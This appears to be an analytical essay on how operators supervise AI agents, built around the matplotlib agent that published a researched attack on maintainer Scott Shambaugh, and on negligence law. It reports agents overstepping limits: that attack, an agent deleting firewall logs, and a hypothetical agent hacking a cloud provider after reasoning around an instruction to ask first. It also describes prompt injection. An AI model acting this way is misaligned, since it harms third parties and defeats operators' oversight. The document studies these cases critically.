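# How operators should supervise AI agents, and what anonymous deployment does to accountability

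## Operators, agents and who controls what

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses a series of actions and carries them out with software tools to reach a goal. A chatbot waits for a new message after each reply, but an agent can keep working unattended, editing files, running programs, writing to strangers, spending money and changing records in other people's systems. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that starts it, gives it access and instructions, and can stop it. Legal texts often use "deployer" or "user" for much the same role.

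Firms and AI laboratories run agents of this kind, and hobbyists can run them on a home computer with free software. Operators need to know what precautions to take, and anyone an agent harms needs to know whom to approach, which is hard to find out when the operator stays hidden.

Definitions of "agent" differ slightly. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes the discussions of a working group of lawyers and officials that IMDA convened. The group also looked for planning and for less human involvement between instruction and outcome. The software described below fits both definitions.

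### How an agent works

For example, an operator might want an agent to fix bugs in public software projects. Many such projects keep their code on GitHub, a hosting site where anyone can report a fault or propose a change, and volunteer maintainers decide which changes to accept. The operator opens an account there, installs agent software on a computer and gives it the goal of finding and fixing bugs in scientific software.

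The language model only takes in text and produces more text. It usually runs on the servers of a model provider, which also holds the operator's account and call logs. The agent software does everything else. It sends the model the operator's instructions, the goal, notes from earlier work and a list of available tools. The model's reply may name a tool and specify how to use it, for instance to search for open bug reports. The software runs that search, adds the results to the text and sends everything back. In later replies, the model may request a file, then an edit, a test run and finally the submission of the change. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request, or when it reaches a limit set in the software.

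The software also needs a credential to act on GitHub, typically a token, which is a long string that the site accepts as proof of the account. GitHub's servers check that the token is valid and permits the action, but not who or what is using it or why.

A model alone keeps nothing between sessions, so the agent software stores notes and loads them back as text. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study, reports that OpenClaw, a popular free program for running agents, keeps those notes in plain text files and a small local database. The stored text can include the agent's own instructions. One bug-fixing agent worked from a character file that contained an invitation for the agent to rewrite it. The agent later published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the matplotlib charting library, who reprinted the file in *An AI Agent Published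 a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog.

Timers let an agent act with nobody present. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, first-time setup creates a job named "Proactive check" that starts the agent's loop every 30 minutes by default. An agent with access to the scheduling tool can also create its own jobs, which keep running after the conversation ends. By their own account in The Shamblog, the operator of the matplotlib agent told it to set up timed jobs for checking mentions, finding projects, submitting changes and answering comments, and to manage those jobs itself. The operator mostly sent replies of five to ten words.

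### Instructions and permissions

An instruction is something the operator tells the agent, such as "Do not comment on anything without asking me." A permission is something the agent is technically able to do regardless of its instructions, such as read a file, post to a site or spend money. An operator who issues a GitHub token without the right to comment has withheld a permission.

A written instruction cannot enforce a limit. The model receives it as text, alongside the bug reports, web pages and error messages that the agent has collected. The instruction influences the reply but doesn't determine it, and unless someone has built a separate check, nothing compares the two before the tool runs. If the model misreads the instruction, or gives more weight to finishing the task, the prohibited action goes ahead. Outsiders can also plant text that competes with the operator's. For example,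 a bug report might contain a line telling any AI that reads it to run a certain command. Security researchers call this prompt injection. OpenClaw's maintainers concede in its security documentation that nobody has solved the problem. They describe guardrails in the system prompt, the standing text sent with every request to the model, as "soft guidance only".

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, describes a case in which a company sets up an agent to install security patches and gives it write access across the file system. An insider asks the agent to apply the patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the insider is outside the privileged IT group. An instruction about logs might or might not have prevented this,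 but the agent could not have deleted them without write access to the log directory.

An agent's permissions are ordinary software settings. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* describes five for commands on the operator's machine: "deny" blocks every command, "allowlist" runs only commands on an approved list, "ask" asks a person about any unlisted command, "auto" sends unlisted commands to an automated reviewer, and "full" runs commands without the usual prompts. In the "deny" and "allowlist" modes, even a persuasive argument in a bug report cannot get a blocked command to run, because the program that blocks it does not consult the model.

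Permissions work only if the agent cannot loosen them. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, an agent with full access can get some changes to the program's configuration without an approval prompt, whereas a restricted agent needs a person's consent. Permissions also don't control the content of messages. A GitHub token that allows comments allows rude and false ones as well as helpful ones. To control content, the operator has to rely on instructions or have a person read each message before it is sent.

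### Who can see and change what

Several parties besides the operator influence what the bug-fixing agent does. IMDA's working group listed nine kinds of actor, but five roles are enough for this example.

| Party | In the example | Can change | Can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The laboratory that trained the model; the makers of the agent software | The model's training and built-in refusals; the software's features and default settings | Its own tests, and little of any one operator's use |
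| Tool maker | GitHub, whose interface the agent calls; authors of add-ons | What the tool does, who may use it and how often | Calls to its own tool, without the reasons for them |
| Model provider | The company hosting the model | Whether the account keeps its access | Requests and replies that pass through its own service |
| Operator | The hobbyist | Task, instructions, permissions, schedule, approvals, shutdown | Potentially everything: the agent's files, logs and accounts |
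| Affected third party | The project's maintainer | Very little beyond rejecting a change, blocking an account or complaining | What the agent sends or publishes |

A model provider sees only part of what an agent does, even when every decision passes through its servers. Anthropic's researchers examined 998,481 tool calls from their public service and had no reliable way to join separate requests into one session of work. They could not tell whether a person later reviewed the output, or whether the financial trades that the model ordered ever took place. With Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, they could follow the work from start to finish, because the company makes the whole product. An operator can limit a provider's view further. The person behind the matplotlib agent switched between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent did.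 An operator who downloads a model and runs it at home has no outside provider, so nobody else holds logs of the model's calls or can cut off access.

Tool makers are just as scattered. ClawHub, the open marketplace for OpenClaw add-ons, had more than 40,000 entries by April 2026, according to *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way to classify agents. Larger companies face the same division of control. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, cites HubSpot, a software firm that coordinates the work of its Breeze agent but may leave design and configuration to customers and see only part of what happens after deployment.

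One organisation can also fill several roles. An AI laboratory that runs its own agent on the internet is the developer, provider and operator. In an ordinary firm, the operator's role tends to be split between the IT department, which sets the permissions, and an employee, who types the request and approves the steps. IMDA distinguishes the two as "deployer" and "end user". A hobbyist fills both roles.

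### What only the operator decides

The developer of a model shapes its general behavior for every customer, but has little idea where any particular agent will end up. The operator cannot retrain the model or remove its bad habits. They pick the task and know that this agent will be writing to volunteers on scientific software projects this week, under this account. They also choose what access it gets, how far it may go before a person has to approve, and when it stops.

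Only the operator can reliably stop an agent completely, by shutting down the program and its timers and revoking its credentials. A model provider can close an account, but the agent software may be able to switch to another model. GitHub can suspend a user name, but that doesn't affect the agent's blog or email. The operator is also best placed to find out what happened, because software such as OpenClaw saves a transcript of each session on the operator's own disk.

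None of this makes the operator responsible for everything unexpected an agent does. IMDA's working group worried about agents that cause harm even after everyone has taken sensible precautions, and about consumers who can't negotiate over the products they use. Many operators also start from settings someone else chose.

### Broad permissions: OpenClaw's defaults

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released OpenClaw in November 2025 under another name. It runs on the user's own computer and calls an outside model, such as Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models. The user sends it instructions through messaging apps.

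In OpenClaw's case, "broad permissions" means roughly that the agent can do whatever its user can do at the keyboard. *ASTELD* describes the program as running with the full privileges of the user's account, typically the person's main login. The maintainers say the assistant can run arbitrary commands on the machine, read and write files, use network services and, if the user connects WhatsApp, send messages to anyone. By default, OpenClaw runs those commands without restricting them to an approved list or asking the user first, according to its *Exec approvals*. Sandboxing, which would confine the agent's tools to an isolated environment, is off until the user turns it on. So on a typical home computer, the bug-fixing agent could also open tax returns, family photographs and saved keys to other services, none of which it needs.

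OpenClaw's maintainers say they chose these defaults deliberately, for one trusted person using their own assistant, and they advise starting with the smallest access that works. They also offer a "cautious" preset, which requires approval for unlisted commands and refuses them if nobody answers. Anthropic's Claude Code, by contrast, requires the user to approve each action by default. Operators are drawn to looser settings because they are more convenient, and an operator who never opens the settings is still the one who granted the agent its access.

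Confining an agent to its own machine can protect the operator's files without limiting what the agent does to other people. The operator of the matplotlib agent ran it in a sandboxed virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, and gave it separate accounts. This protected the operator's personal data but not people on GitHub, because the agent could still post there and on its own public blog.

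### What an agent can hide

Concealment comes in three kinds, and people often run them together.

Anonymous deployment means running an agent so that the people it affects cannot learn who its operator is. The agent may still be openly an AI. A maintainer who receives a bad change from such an agent knows an AI wrote it but has no person to write to.

A stable pseudonym hides less because the agent keeps one name, and usually one account, over time. Maintainers can look up what it did last month, warn each other about it and block it without knowing its operator's legal name. They could learn that name only if someone, perhaps the hosting site or the model provider, can connect the pseudonym to a person and is willing to do so.

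Hiding that an agent is an AI is different from hiding who operates it. An account with a human name and a plausible biography might lead a maintainer to spend an evening coaching what they believe is a human newcomer. An operator could also do this under their own real name, and the maintainer would then know whom to contact but still be mistaken about who wrote the message.

The matplotlib agent shows how these combine. It used a consistent handle, crabby-rathbun. In a short blog post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the programmer Willison (2026) judged its proposed change "clearly AI generated" and pointed to the crustacean emoji on its profile, a nod to OpenClaw's lobster theme. Outsiders could therefore tell fairly quickly what the agent was and follow what it did, but they could not tell who ran it. The operator later came forward, but anonymously. Operators usually have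 to make an effort to be open about any of these points, because most of the products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* have no mechanism for disclosing that they are AI or for verifying identity.

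## The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

On 11 February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a post of about 1,100 words attacking Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer who had rejected its code. Shambaugh wrote four posts about the episode on The Shamblog, the last after the agent's operator came forward. The agent acted in public on GitHub and its own blog, so outsiders could reconstruct much of what it did. Almost everything known about the operator's side comes from a statement the operator published anonymously.

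### The rejected code

Shambaugh had noticed that a few lines of matplotlib would run faster with a different function for combining columns of numbers. He measured the gain and proposed the change in an issue, GitHub's term for an entry in a project's list of faults and ideas. He explained on The Shamblog that this took longer than making the change himself would have. He wrote the issue to give new programmers an easy first contribution, with maintainers on hand to guide them, and it carried the label "Good first issue".

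The agent took on the issue. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a log that the agent posted on its blog the same day, describes checking where the replacement was safe, editing three files and cutting the running time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. The agent then opened a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into a project's code. Shambaugh closed it, commenting that "this issue is intended for human contributors". Matplotlib's policy already required a human in the loop for new code, to limit the burden on volunteer reviewers, and he thought the effort of teaching a contributor would be wasted on an AI agent. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth having, so they wouldn't have merged the change from anyone.

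By the agent's account, everything from submitting the code to publishing the attack took two hours. After the rejection, it used GitHub's command-line tool to look up Shambaugh's profile and past contributions. It found that matplotlib had accepted at least seven of his performance improvements, including one with a 25% gain, and called it hypocritical of him to reject its own 36% improvement. It published a post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" and linked to it in a comment on the closed pull request. *12th February 2026* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the comment, which ended: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The first version of the comment had a faulty link, so the agent deleted it and posted another.

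The agent did all this with the same access it used for its ordinary work. It searched Shambaugh's record with the tool it used to submit code, and published the attack with the commands it used to publish progress reports. In its log, the agent attributed the closure to "ego and insecurity", which a list of someone's past code changes cannot show. It left out the actual reason, which was that the maintainers had set the task aside for beginners.

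Under "What I Learned", the log included the lines "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The agent's next steps were to watch whether Shambaugh responded, perhaps appeal to the other maintainers, and document future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". So its plan to continue the dispute was public on its blog from the first day.

### The apology and the six days after the attack

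The agent posted an apology during the same stretch of activity, but the attack stayed online. The agent also kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about the results. Shambaugh publicly asked the agent's owner to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred. To rule out impostors, he asked the owner to send him a unique key and then post it from one of the agent's accounts.

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog rather than to his account or the full GitHub discussion. This is his impression, not a count, but it fits the post, which was emotional and easy to follow, while checking it meant reading a long technical thread. He spent hours that same day drafting a reply. He was unusually well prepared, because he had experimented with AI agents and had already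 removed his personal details from data brokers' sites.

Ars Technica, a major technology news site, then covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. It retracted the article and admitted that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations. The agent did not make this error, but the episode shows how quickly an incident can spread beyond anything the agent's operator could delete.

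The operator came forward about six days after the attack, while the agent was still running. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down and asked GitHub to keep the account visible as a public record. The account then became inactive.

### How the operator supervised it

In the statement, which Shambaugh quoted at length on The Shamblog, the operator called the project "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The operator gave the agent the role of an autonomous scientific coder, and it ran scheduled jobs that it managed itself on a sandboxed machine.

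The operator also told the agent to build a website and blog often about its work, so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages. This made a public blog the operator's main way of monitoring the agent. An operator who follows an agent this way sees a bad post no earlier than any other reader. The operator said they had not reviewed the attack before it was published.

The agent at least sometimes told its operator about comments or mentions on pull requests, and the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me" or "respond how you want". It is unknown whether the agent told the operator when Shambaugh closed the pull request.

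After the agent had linked to the attack on GitHub, it told the operator about the negative feedback. The operator said their whole response was "you should act more professional". In a later GitHub comment, the agent said instead that it had received guidance to "work out issues with maintainers" and not to waste tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) on arguing. The operator may have sent more than one message, or the model may have invented some of this. Shambaugh advised against relying much on the comment, which he found confused because it also appeared to claim that the agent had deployed itself. In both versions, the correction came after the attack, and neither version includes an instruction to take the post down.

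The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quoted the operator's apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh called the apology half-hearted. The operator did not explain why they kept the agent running for those six days.

### The personality file

The operator published a copy of the agent's character file, SOUL.md. It began: "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" The standard file that comes with OpenClaw opens more mildly, with the agent "becoming someone". The agent's file told it to have strong opinions and stop hedging, while the standard file recommends having opinions. An entry headed "Don't stand down" told the agent not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". Others told it to be resourceful, call things out and always support free speech.

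Shambaugh thought it was easy to see how a model given this character would write a rant about someone who had rejected its code. The line "Don't stand down" seems to fit the situation closely, but this explanation is inferred from the wording. A proper test would run the same model on the same rejection with and without the suspect lines, but no outsider knows which model it was.

Other lines in the file discouraged an attack. One recommended "Charm over cruelty", and the section "The Only Real Rule" read: "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." On any ordinary reading, the first part of that rule forbids a public attack on a volunteer, but the agent made one anyway. The file also instructed the agent to work things out for itself first and ask only if stuck. It contained no instruction to check with the operator before publishing or to leave named people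 out of posts.

Some of the advice also seems written for private conversation between an assistant and its owner. The entry on calling things out, for instance, is about telling the user when they are about to do something dumb. An owner may enjoy such bluntness, but this agent wrote mostly to strangers.

Shambaugh was most struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained none of the elaborate jailbreaking prompts people usually use to get a model past its safety training. He quoted another blogger, Theahura, who called the configuration "very tame" and pointed out that it never told the agent to be malicious. That makes it harder to say what the operator should have foreseen. Yet in one of the scenarios Shambaugh considered likely, the attack was a predictable result of the same file. Both views can be partly right, since trouble with maintainers seems easy to predict from these lines,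 while a researched attack on one of them is a more specific outcome.

The invitation for the agent to rewrite the file comes with OpenClaw, and the agent was also instructed to tell the user about any change. The operator still could not say when "Don't stand down" and the free speech entry had appeared or changed. They said the agent had been connected early on to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and had picked up material there.

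The spelling complicates this explanation. The free speech entry refers to the "1st ammendment", and the opening line has "Your" for "You're". Shambaugh took both as signs of a human writer, because language models seldom make such mistakes. So one of the two entries that the operator could not date looks like a person typed it. A saved copy of each version would probably have settled the question. Shambaugh had asked for the file's history before the operator came forward, but the operator published only one version. The agent's blog also carried a copy, without the last few lines, but the operator had access to the blog too, so the match between the copies proves little.

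### Three explanations

After going through the evidence, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it. He estimated a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent.

There is strong evidence that the account was not run by a human posing as an AI agent. After Shambaugh asked for help with forensics, Robert Lehmann showed him how to extract the account's activity from GitHub, and Shambaugh used those instructions to build a fuller data set. The account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack came 8 hours into that stretch. The agent had also written posts of around 1,000 words back to back, after research too broad for a person to have done by hand in the time. The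 posts contained invented facts and many stylistic marks of AI writing. The operator's statement, by contrast, wandered and contained spelling mistakes. It also used curly apostrophes where the agent's posts had straight ones, which suggests that someone wrote it in a word processor and pasted it in.

Shambaugh still gave the impostor theory a 5% chance, partly because nobody had seen an agent make this kind of attack before. He also cited an early study from Tsinghua University, which estimated that humans masquerading as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. He noted that the figure might include people who only prompted their agents, which would make it weaker evidence of impostors.

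Most of this evidence does little to show whether the operator ordered the attack. The operator could have typed a one-line instruction in the seventh hour, and the GitHub record would look the same. Willison raised this doubt the day after the attack. He thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do on its own, but also that someone could easily prompt one to do it while staying in full control.

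The evidence that the agent acted on its own includes the operator's denial, the agent's comment that guidance came only afterwards, and a personality file that fits the behavior. Shambaugh also argued that a troll would probably not have apologized or stopped at one target, and would have had little reason to expect the post to go viral. He thought that leaving the attack up after the apology suggested nobody was controlling the agent. The operator also eventually came forward, when they could have tried to hide their involvement.

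There are reasons to suspect that the operator directed the attack. The operator is anonymous and may have made up both the statement and the file. They could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours, and they might have wanted to join in the excitement around OpenClaw. Waiting six days also does not suggest much remorse over an accident. Someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency token within an hour or two of the story taking off on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The token gave somebody a way to profit, though Shambaugh thought opportunistic outsiders had more likely created it.

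The arguments from motive seem weaker than the forensic ones, because an operator who ordered the attack out of irritation and was then frightened by the reaction might also have produced a record of one attack, an apology and a long silence. How far to move from Shambaugh's 20% estimate, in either direction, depends largely on how much one trusts the denial.

He split the autonomous explanation into two versions. In one, the operator wrote the combative file more or less as published and then paid too little attention. In the other, the agent's edits gradually changed the file. His best guess was a mixture, in which the operator wrote several lines, supervised loosely and let the agent add others. He suspected that once the story spread, the operator was too interested in the experiment to stop it.

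Shambaugh argued that the exact scenario hardly matters, because in all of them personalised attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace. That is a fair point about the danger to people in his position. The scenario matters more when judging the operator, because ordering an attack is a different failing from neglecting to prevent one. The operator's messages fall somewhere between the two. "Respond how you want" doesn't order an attack, but it lets the agent choose what to say to a stranger.

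### What nobody outside can check

The statement appeared on the agent's blog, which is reasonable evidence that whoever wrote it controlled the agent. Outsiders mostly have to take the operator's word for the rest. Shambaugh had no record of the agent's activity apart from its public actions on GitHub. OpenClaw's session transcripts may well still be on the operator's disk, but an anonymous operator is under little pressure to produce them.

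Without those records, nobody can establish when the operator first learned of the attack, or whether the agent had mentioned the rejection to them beforehand. Nor can anyone check the claim of "five to ten word replies" or the description of the sandbox. The model behind the post is also unknown. *Incident 1373* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists an "Unknown deployer" and an "Unknown large language model". As a result, no developer has a clear reason to look for a fault in its own product.

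Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and background, but kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

### The choices a later judge would examine

Someone deciding whether the operator took reasonable care would have at least these choices to consider, if the statement is accurate:

- The operator set the agent to work on volunteers' projects and let it find those projects itself. One of them required a human in the loop for new code.
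- They gave it a public blog, let it publish without review, and relied on the same blog to follow its work.
- They kept the agent away from their own data and accounts, while giving it accounts from which it could write to other people.
- They let it manage its own scheduled jobs, and it worked through the night.
- When it reported comments from maintainers, they usually told it to respond without asking.
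- They ran it with a combative personality file that it could edit, and could not later say when some of the lines had appeared.
- They kept any one model provider from seeing all of the agent's work.
- On hearing about the negative feedback, they told it to act more professionally. They did not report pausing it or removing the post.
- They left it running for six days after the attack and have not explained why.
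- They did not identify themselves to Shambaugh during those six days, and withheld their name when they came forward.

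## How much care is reasonable

The operator of the matplotlib agent let it publish without review and left it running overnight. Whether that was careless depends on what a reasonable person would have done in the same position. Courts already ask this about drivers, doctors and barge owners under the law of negligence. The standard of care is the level of precaution that this law requires. Lawfare, a legal analysis site, describes negligence as the general default among the American liability rules that could apply to AI agents.

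### The elements of negligence

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove several separate points, which lawyers call elements. They are much the same across common law countries. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, lists five for American state courts:

- Duty of care: the defendant had a legal obligation to be careful towards the claimant.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than the standard requires.
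- Factual causation: the breach in fact led to the harm.
- Proximate cause: the harm is close enough to the breach for liability to be fair.
- Injury: the claimant suffered a loss that the law recognises.

Supervision matters mainly to breach, because that element concerns what the operator did or failed to do. In the United States a judge decides whether a duty exists, and a jury usually decides whether the defendant breached it. Jurors consider how likely an injury would have seemed to a reasonable person in the defendant's position, how serious it might have been, and what precautions were available. They are supposed to go by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. For the matplotlib agent, that means judging the setup as it looked on 10 February, the day before the attack.

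Careless conduct is still careless when it happens to cause little or no harm. Abungu repeats an example about two friends who drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They owe very different damages but were equally negligent, because both put other people in the same danger. By the same reasoning, an operator whose unreviewed agent has so far published only routine progress reports may have been just as careless as one whose agent attacked somebody.

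### The Hand rule

The best-known way of weighing likelihood, seriousness and precautions comes from an accident in New York harbor. In January 1944 a barge called the Anna C, carrying flour, broke away from a Manhattan pier with five other barges, shortly after two men from a tug had adjusted its ropes. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. Two tugs that came to help had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat. But its attendant, the bargee, had gone ashore at five o'clock the previous evening, and nobody noticed the leak before the barge sank.

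The appeals court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving her unattended. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, made the owner's duty depend on three variables: the probability P that the barge will break away, the gravity L of the injury if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable if

B < P × L

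Reasonable care requires a precaution when its burden is less than the harm it would prevent, weighted by how likely that harm is without it.

The bargee was away for 21 hours. Hand accepted that the bargee's presence would not have stopped the barge from breaking loose, since the men from the tug would have ignored him. But he could have found the leak and called for help. The owner therefore recovered all of the damage from the collision but only two thirds of the loss from the sinking. An operator who checks an agent every few hours might likewise fail to stop it from publishing a harmful post but still be in time to take the post down.

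Hand also reviewed earlier cases, which show how much depends on the circumstances. In one, the court held a vessel at fault although its bargee had only gone ashore for breakfast, because he must have known that the dockworkers were likely to cast off its lines. In another, the court excused a bargee who was away all night with no apparent danger. "The barge must not be the bargee's prison," Hand wrote, and he held only that the owner should have had someone on board during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had some excuse. He did not decide what was required at night, and thought local custom might settle it. But an 1843 decision he cited held a schooner liable for breaking loose in a gale with nobody aboard, although leaving vessels empty was the custom in that harbor.

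An agent that can reach strangers at any hour could harm someone at any hour, like a barge in a harbor that is always busy. Unlike the barge's owner, the agent's operator can switch off the timers before going to bed. This has almost no downside unless the work is urgent, so an operator who lets an agent publish overnight needs a reason.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. An agent publishes ten posts a week on a public blog. Its operator values their time at $60 an hour and needs three minutes to read a post, so reviewing all ten costs $30 a week. One post in 2,000 does $20,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $10 per post, or $100 a week.

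The operator won't catch every bad post, so the cost of review has to be weighed against only the harm it would prevent. If the operator catches a share r of the expected harm, review is due when 30 < r × 100, that is, when r is above 30%. An operator who reads the posts with moderate care would probably catch more than that, at least for open attacks on named people.

Suppose also that two of the ten posts name a real person, and that those two carry $90 of the $100.

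| Precaution | Weekly cost | Most it could prevent | Is it due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all ten posts | $30 | $100 | Yes, if the reader catches over 30% |
| Read only the two that name a person | $6 | $90 | Yes, if the reader catches over 7% |
| Read the other eight as well | $24 more | $10 more | No |
| Check all 2,000 tool calls, at 20 seconds each | About $667 | $100 | No |

Checking every tool call would take about 11 hours a week. Most calls are searches, file reads and test runs that cannot hurt anyone, and the rule does not require reviewing those. A call that deletes records or sends money would need its own calculation.

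The answer depends heavily on the probability of serious harm. If one post in 20,000 caused serious harm, the expected harm would be $10 a week, and even a perfect reader would not be worth $30. The break-even point for a perfect reader is about one harmful post in 6,700. Operators can't tell from their own experience whether their agent's rate is above or below that. At one in 2,000, an agent that publishes ten posts a week does serious harm about once every four years. It has an 88% chance of getting through any six months without doing so, so the fact that an agent has never done serious harm is weak evidence that it is safe.

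### What the rule leaves out

Nobody knows the real figure that "one post in 2,000" stands in for. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Nanda Min Htin, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, applies the Hand rule to people who oversee AI and finds the burden as hard to estimate as the probability. He warns that courts without usable numbers tend to infer from the accident itself that someone left out a precaution. He wants organisations that deploy AI to report major failures and near misses to a central database, which would give courts and insurers at least some data.

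*Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing blame through AI systems, argues that an AI system's own risk assessments could be another source for the probability and the loss, and that claimants could obtain them as evidence. These estimates may be poor, but a log showing that an agent rated a step as dangerous shortly before taking it would still be awkward for an operator who had set nothing up to stop it.

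The share of harm that a reviewer catches is also uncertain, and it probably falls as the reviewer's workload grows. Htin points out that people get worse at spotting anomalies when they passively watch a system that nearly always works. He cites the pilots of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021 after they failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. Someone in their eleventh hour of checking tool calls would miss a lot, so checking them is worth even less than the table suggests.

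The Hand rule adds up gains and losses as if they belonged to one person, but the operator saves the $30 and gets whatever benefit the agent brings, while the $20,000 loss falls on a stranger who never agreed to the risk. Some legal scholars, as Htin acknowledges, reject this economic approach in favor of theories such as corrective justice, which is concerned with what a wrongdoer owes the person they have wronged. On that view, an operator can't justify harming a maintainer's reputation by showing that it was worth slightly less than the reviewer's time. This objection matters most when the sums are close. When the precaution is half an hour of reading, both approaches will usually recommend it.

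The standard also moves as precautions become easier to take. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal infrastructure for AI, observes that a profession's standard of competent practice shifts when it adopts a new tool. Financial regulation already requires automatic checks on trades before they go out. An operator who could easily have had software hold back every post that names a person for review will find it harder to argue that review was too much trouble.

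### Which harms are foreseeable

Negligence law requires precautions only against harm that a reasonable person would have anticipated. Lawyers expect disputes over this requirement, known as foreseeability. According to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026), a defendant might well argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen what the agent did.

IMDA's paper separates three things a defendant might have foreseen: the risk that the agent would cause any harm, the type of harm, such as financial loss or physical injury, and the manner in which the harm came about. In general, the law requires the risk and the type to be foreseeable, but not the manner. In the paper's example, a company's trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company may never have imagined theft, but it would have expected that the agent might lose people money, if only through bad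 trades.

A lot then depends on how broadly one describes the harm. Abungu expects claimants to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to focus on the exact chain of events. A claimant in Shambaugh's position would say that an agent with a public blog might damage someone's reputation. The operator would say that nobody had ever seen an agent research a volunteer's coding history and publish an attack on him. Both statements can be true, but the operator's mostly concerns how the harm happened.

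American courts don't always disregard how an injury happened. They ask whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk", but Abungu notes that a claim can still fail on proximate cause if the harm resulted from an unexpected chain of events.

### Alice's agent and the midnight booking

IMDA's working group applied these ideas to a hypothetical user called Alice. She has a general-purpose assistant, made by Company Y, that operates a web browser much as a person would. Y warns in its terms of use that the agent may sometimes do unexpected things and that users remain responsible for its actions. Alice gives the agent a link to a document, hosted by a cloud company, Z, that contains her name, phone number and credit card details, including a payment limit. With every new task, she tells the agent to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact, such as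 making a purchase she has not already authorised.

Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document. It hacks into Z's servers to get it. The break-in causes Z further downtime and financial loss, and it makes other customers' documents public, which leads to identity theft. The agent's written reasoning shows that it recognised the hack as a high-impact action and would normally have consulted Alice, but she was asleep and the class might soon be full.

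The group named two precautions that a user like Alice might take. One was to put safeguards in her prompt, which she had done, and the other was to monitor the agent while it worked. The group hesitated over monitoring because an agent that can do almost anything in a browser can also go wrong at almost any moment. Alice would have to watch it constantly, and the burden would grow with every task she gave it. She could easily have stayed up until midnight once, but nothing about booking a class gave her reason to think that night was dangerous.

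The group proposed comparing Alice's behavior with that of a "reasonable non-technical user", at least for a general-purpose agent that a company markets to the public. Sorting all users by skill seemed unwieldy, but a court could still expect more from a particular person, much as the law distinguishes executive from non-executive directors. Alice probably did enough by this standard. The matplotlib operator would have more trouble relying on it, because they had set up a virtual machine, separate accounts and models from several providers.

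Alice's safeguard was an instruction, and the agent reasoned its way around it. She may not have been able to fix that weakness. An approval gate would have stopped the agent until a person approved the exact action, but then Alice would not have got a place in the class. The group thought Company Y could reasonably have tested how well the agent followed instructions and built in ways for users to oversee it. If Y had offered an approval gate and Alice had switched it off to save time, her position would look much worse.

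The other companies acted fairly responsibly. The browser tool worked as designed, and Z had taken industry-standard security measures. But the group wondered whether sites such as Z might in future need specific protections against AI agents, such as tests that block automated visitors.

If everyone in the story took reasonable care, negligence law would leave the losses with Z and the people whose data leaked. The group therefore considered strict liability, which does not require proof of fault.

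### Known unpredictability

Anyone who has read a product's warnings knows that an agent may do something unexpected. Lawyers disagree about whether this makes the surprises foreseeable.

Some members of IMDA's group thought it did. They argued that agents are already known for behavior nobody planned, so the people who build and run them have foreseen the unpredictability and accepted the risk. Members also noted that someone chooses how much autonomy an agent gets, for example by giving it a web browser. Abungu similarly argues that developers designed their systems to be opaque and autonomous, so it would be unfair to let them use the resulting unpredictability as a defense. He limits his proposal to developers and to personal injury. The same reasoning seems to fit an operator who deliberately turns off approval prompts, but it fits less well with one who never knew the setting existed.

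Other lawyers doubt that the ordinary foreseeability test works for AI systems. Abungu cites Yavar Bathaee, who asks how a reasonable person could foresee the behavior of a system when its own builders cannot. In Alice's case, the IMDA group found it arguable that hacking a cloud provider was an abnormal escalation for an assistant that runs daily errands. Saying that something unforeseen was bound to happen is not enough, because the law requires an identifiable type of harm. The Hand rule requires one too, because nobody can estimate P and L, or choose a precaution, without knowing what kind of harm to expect.

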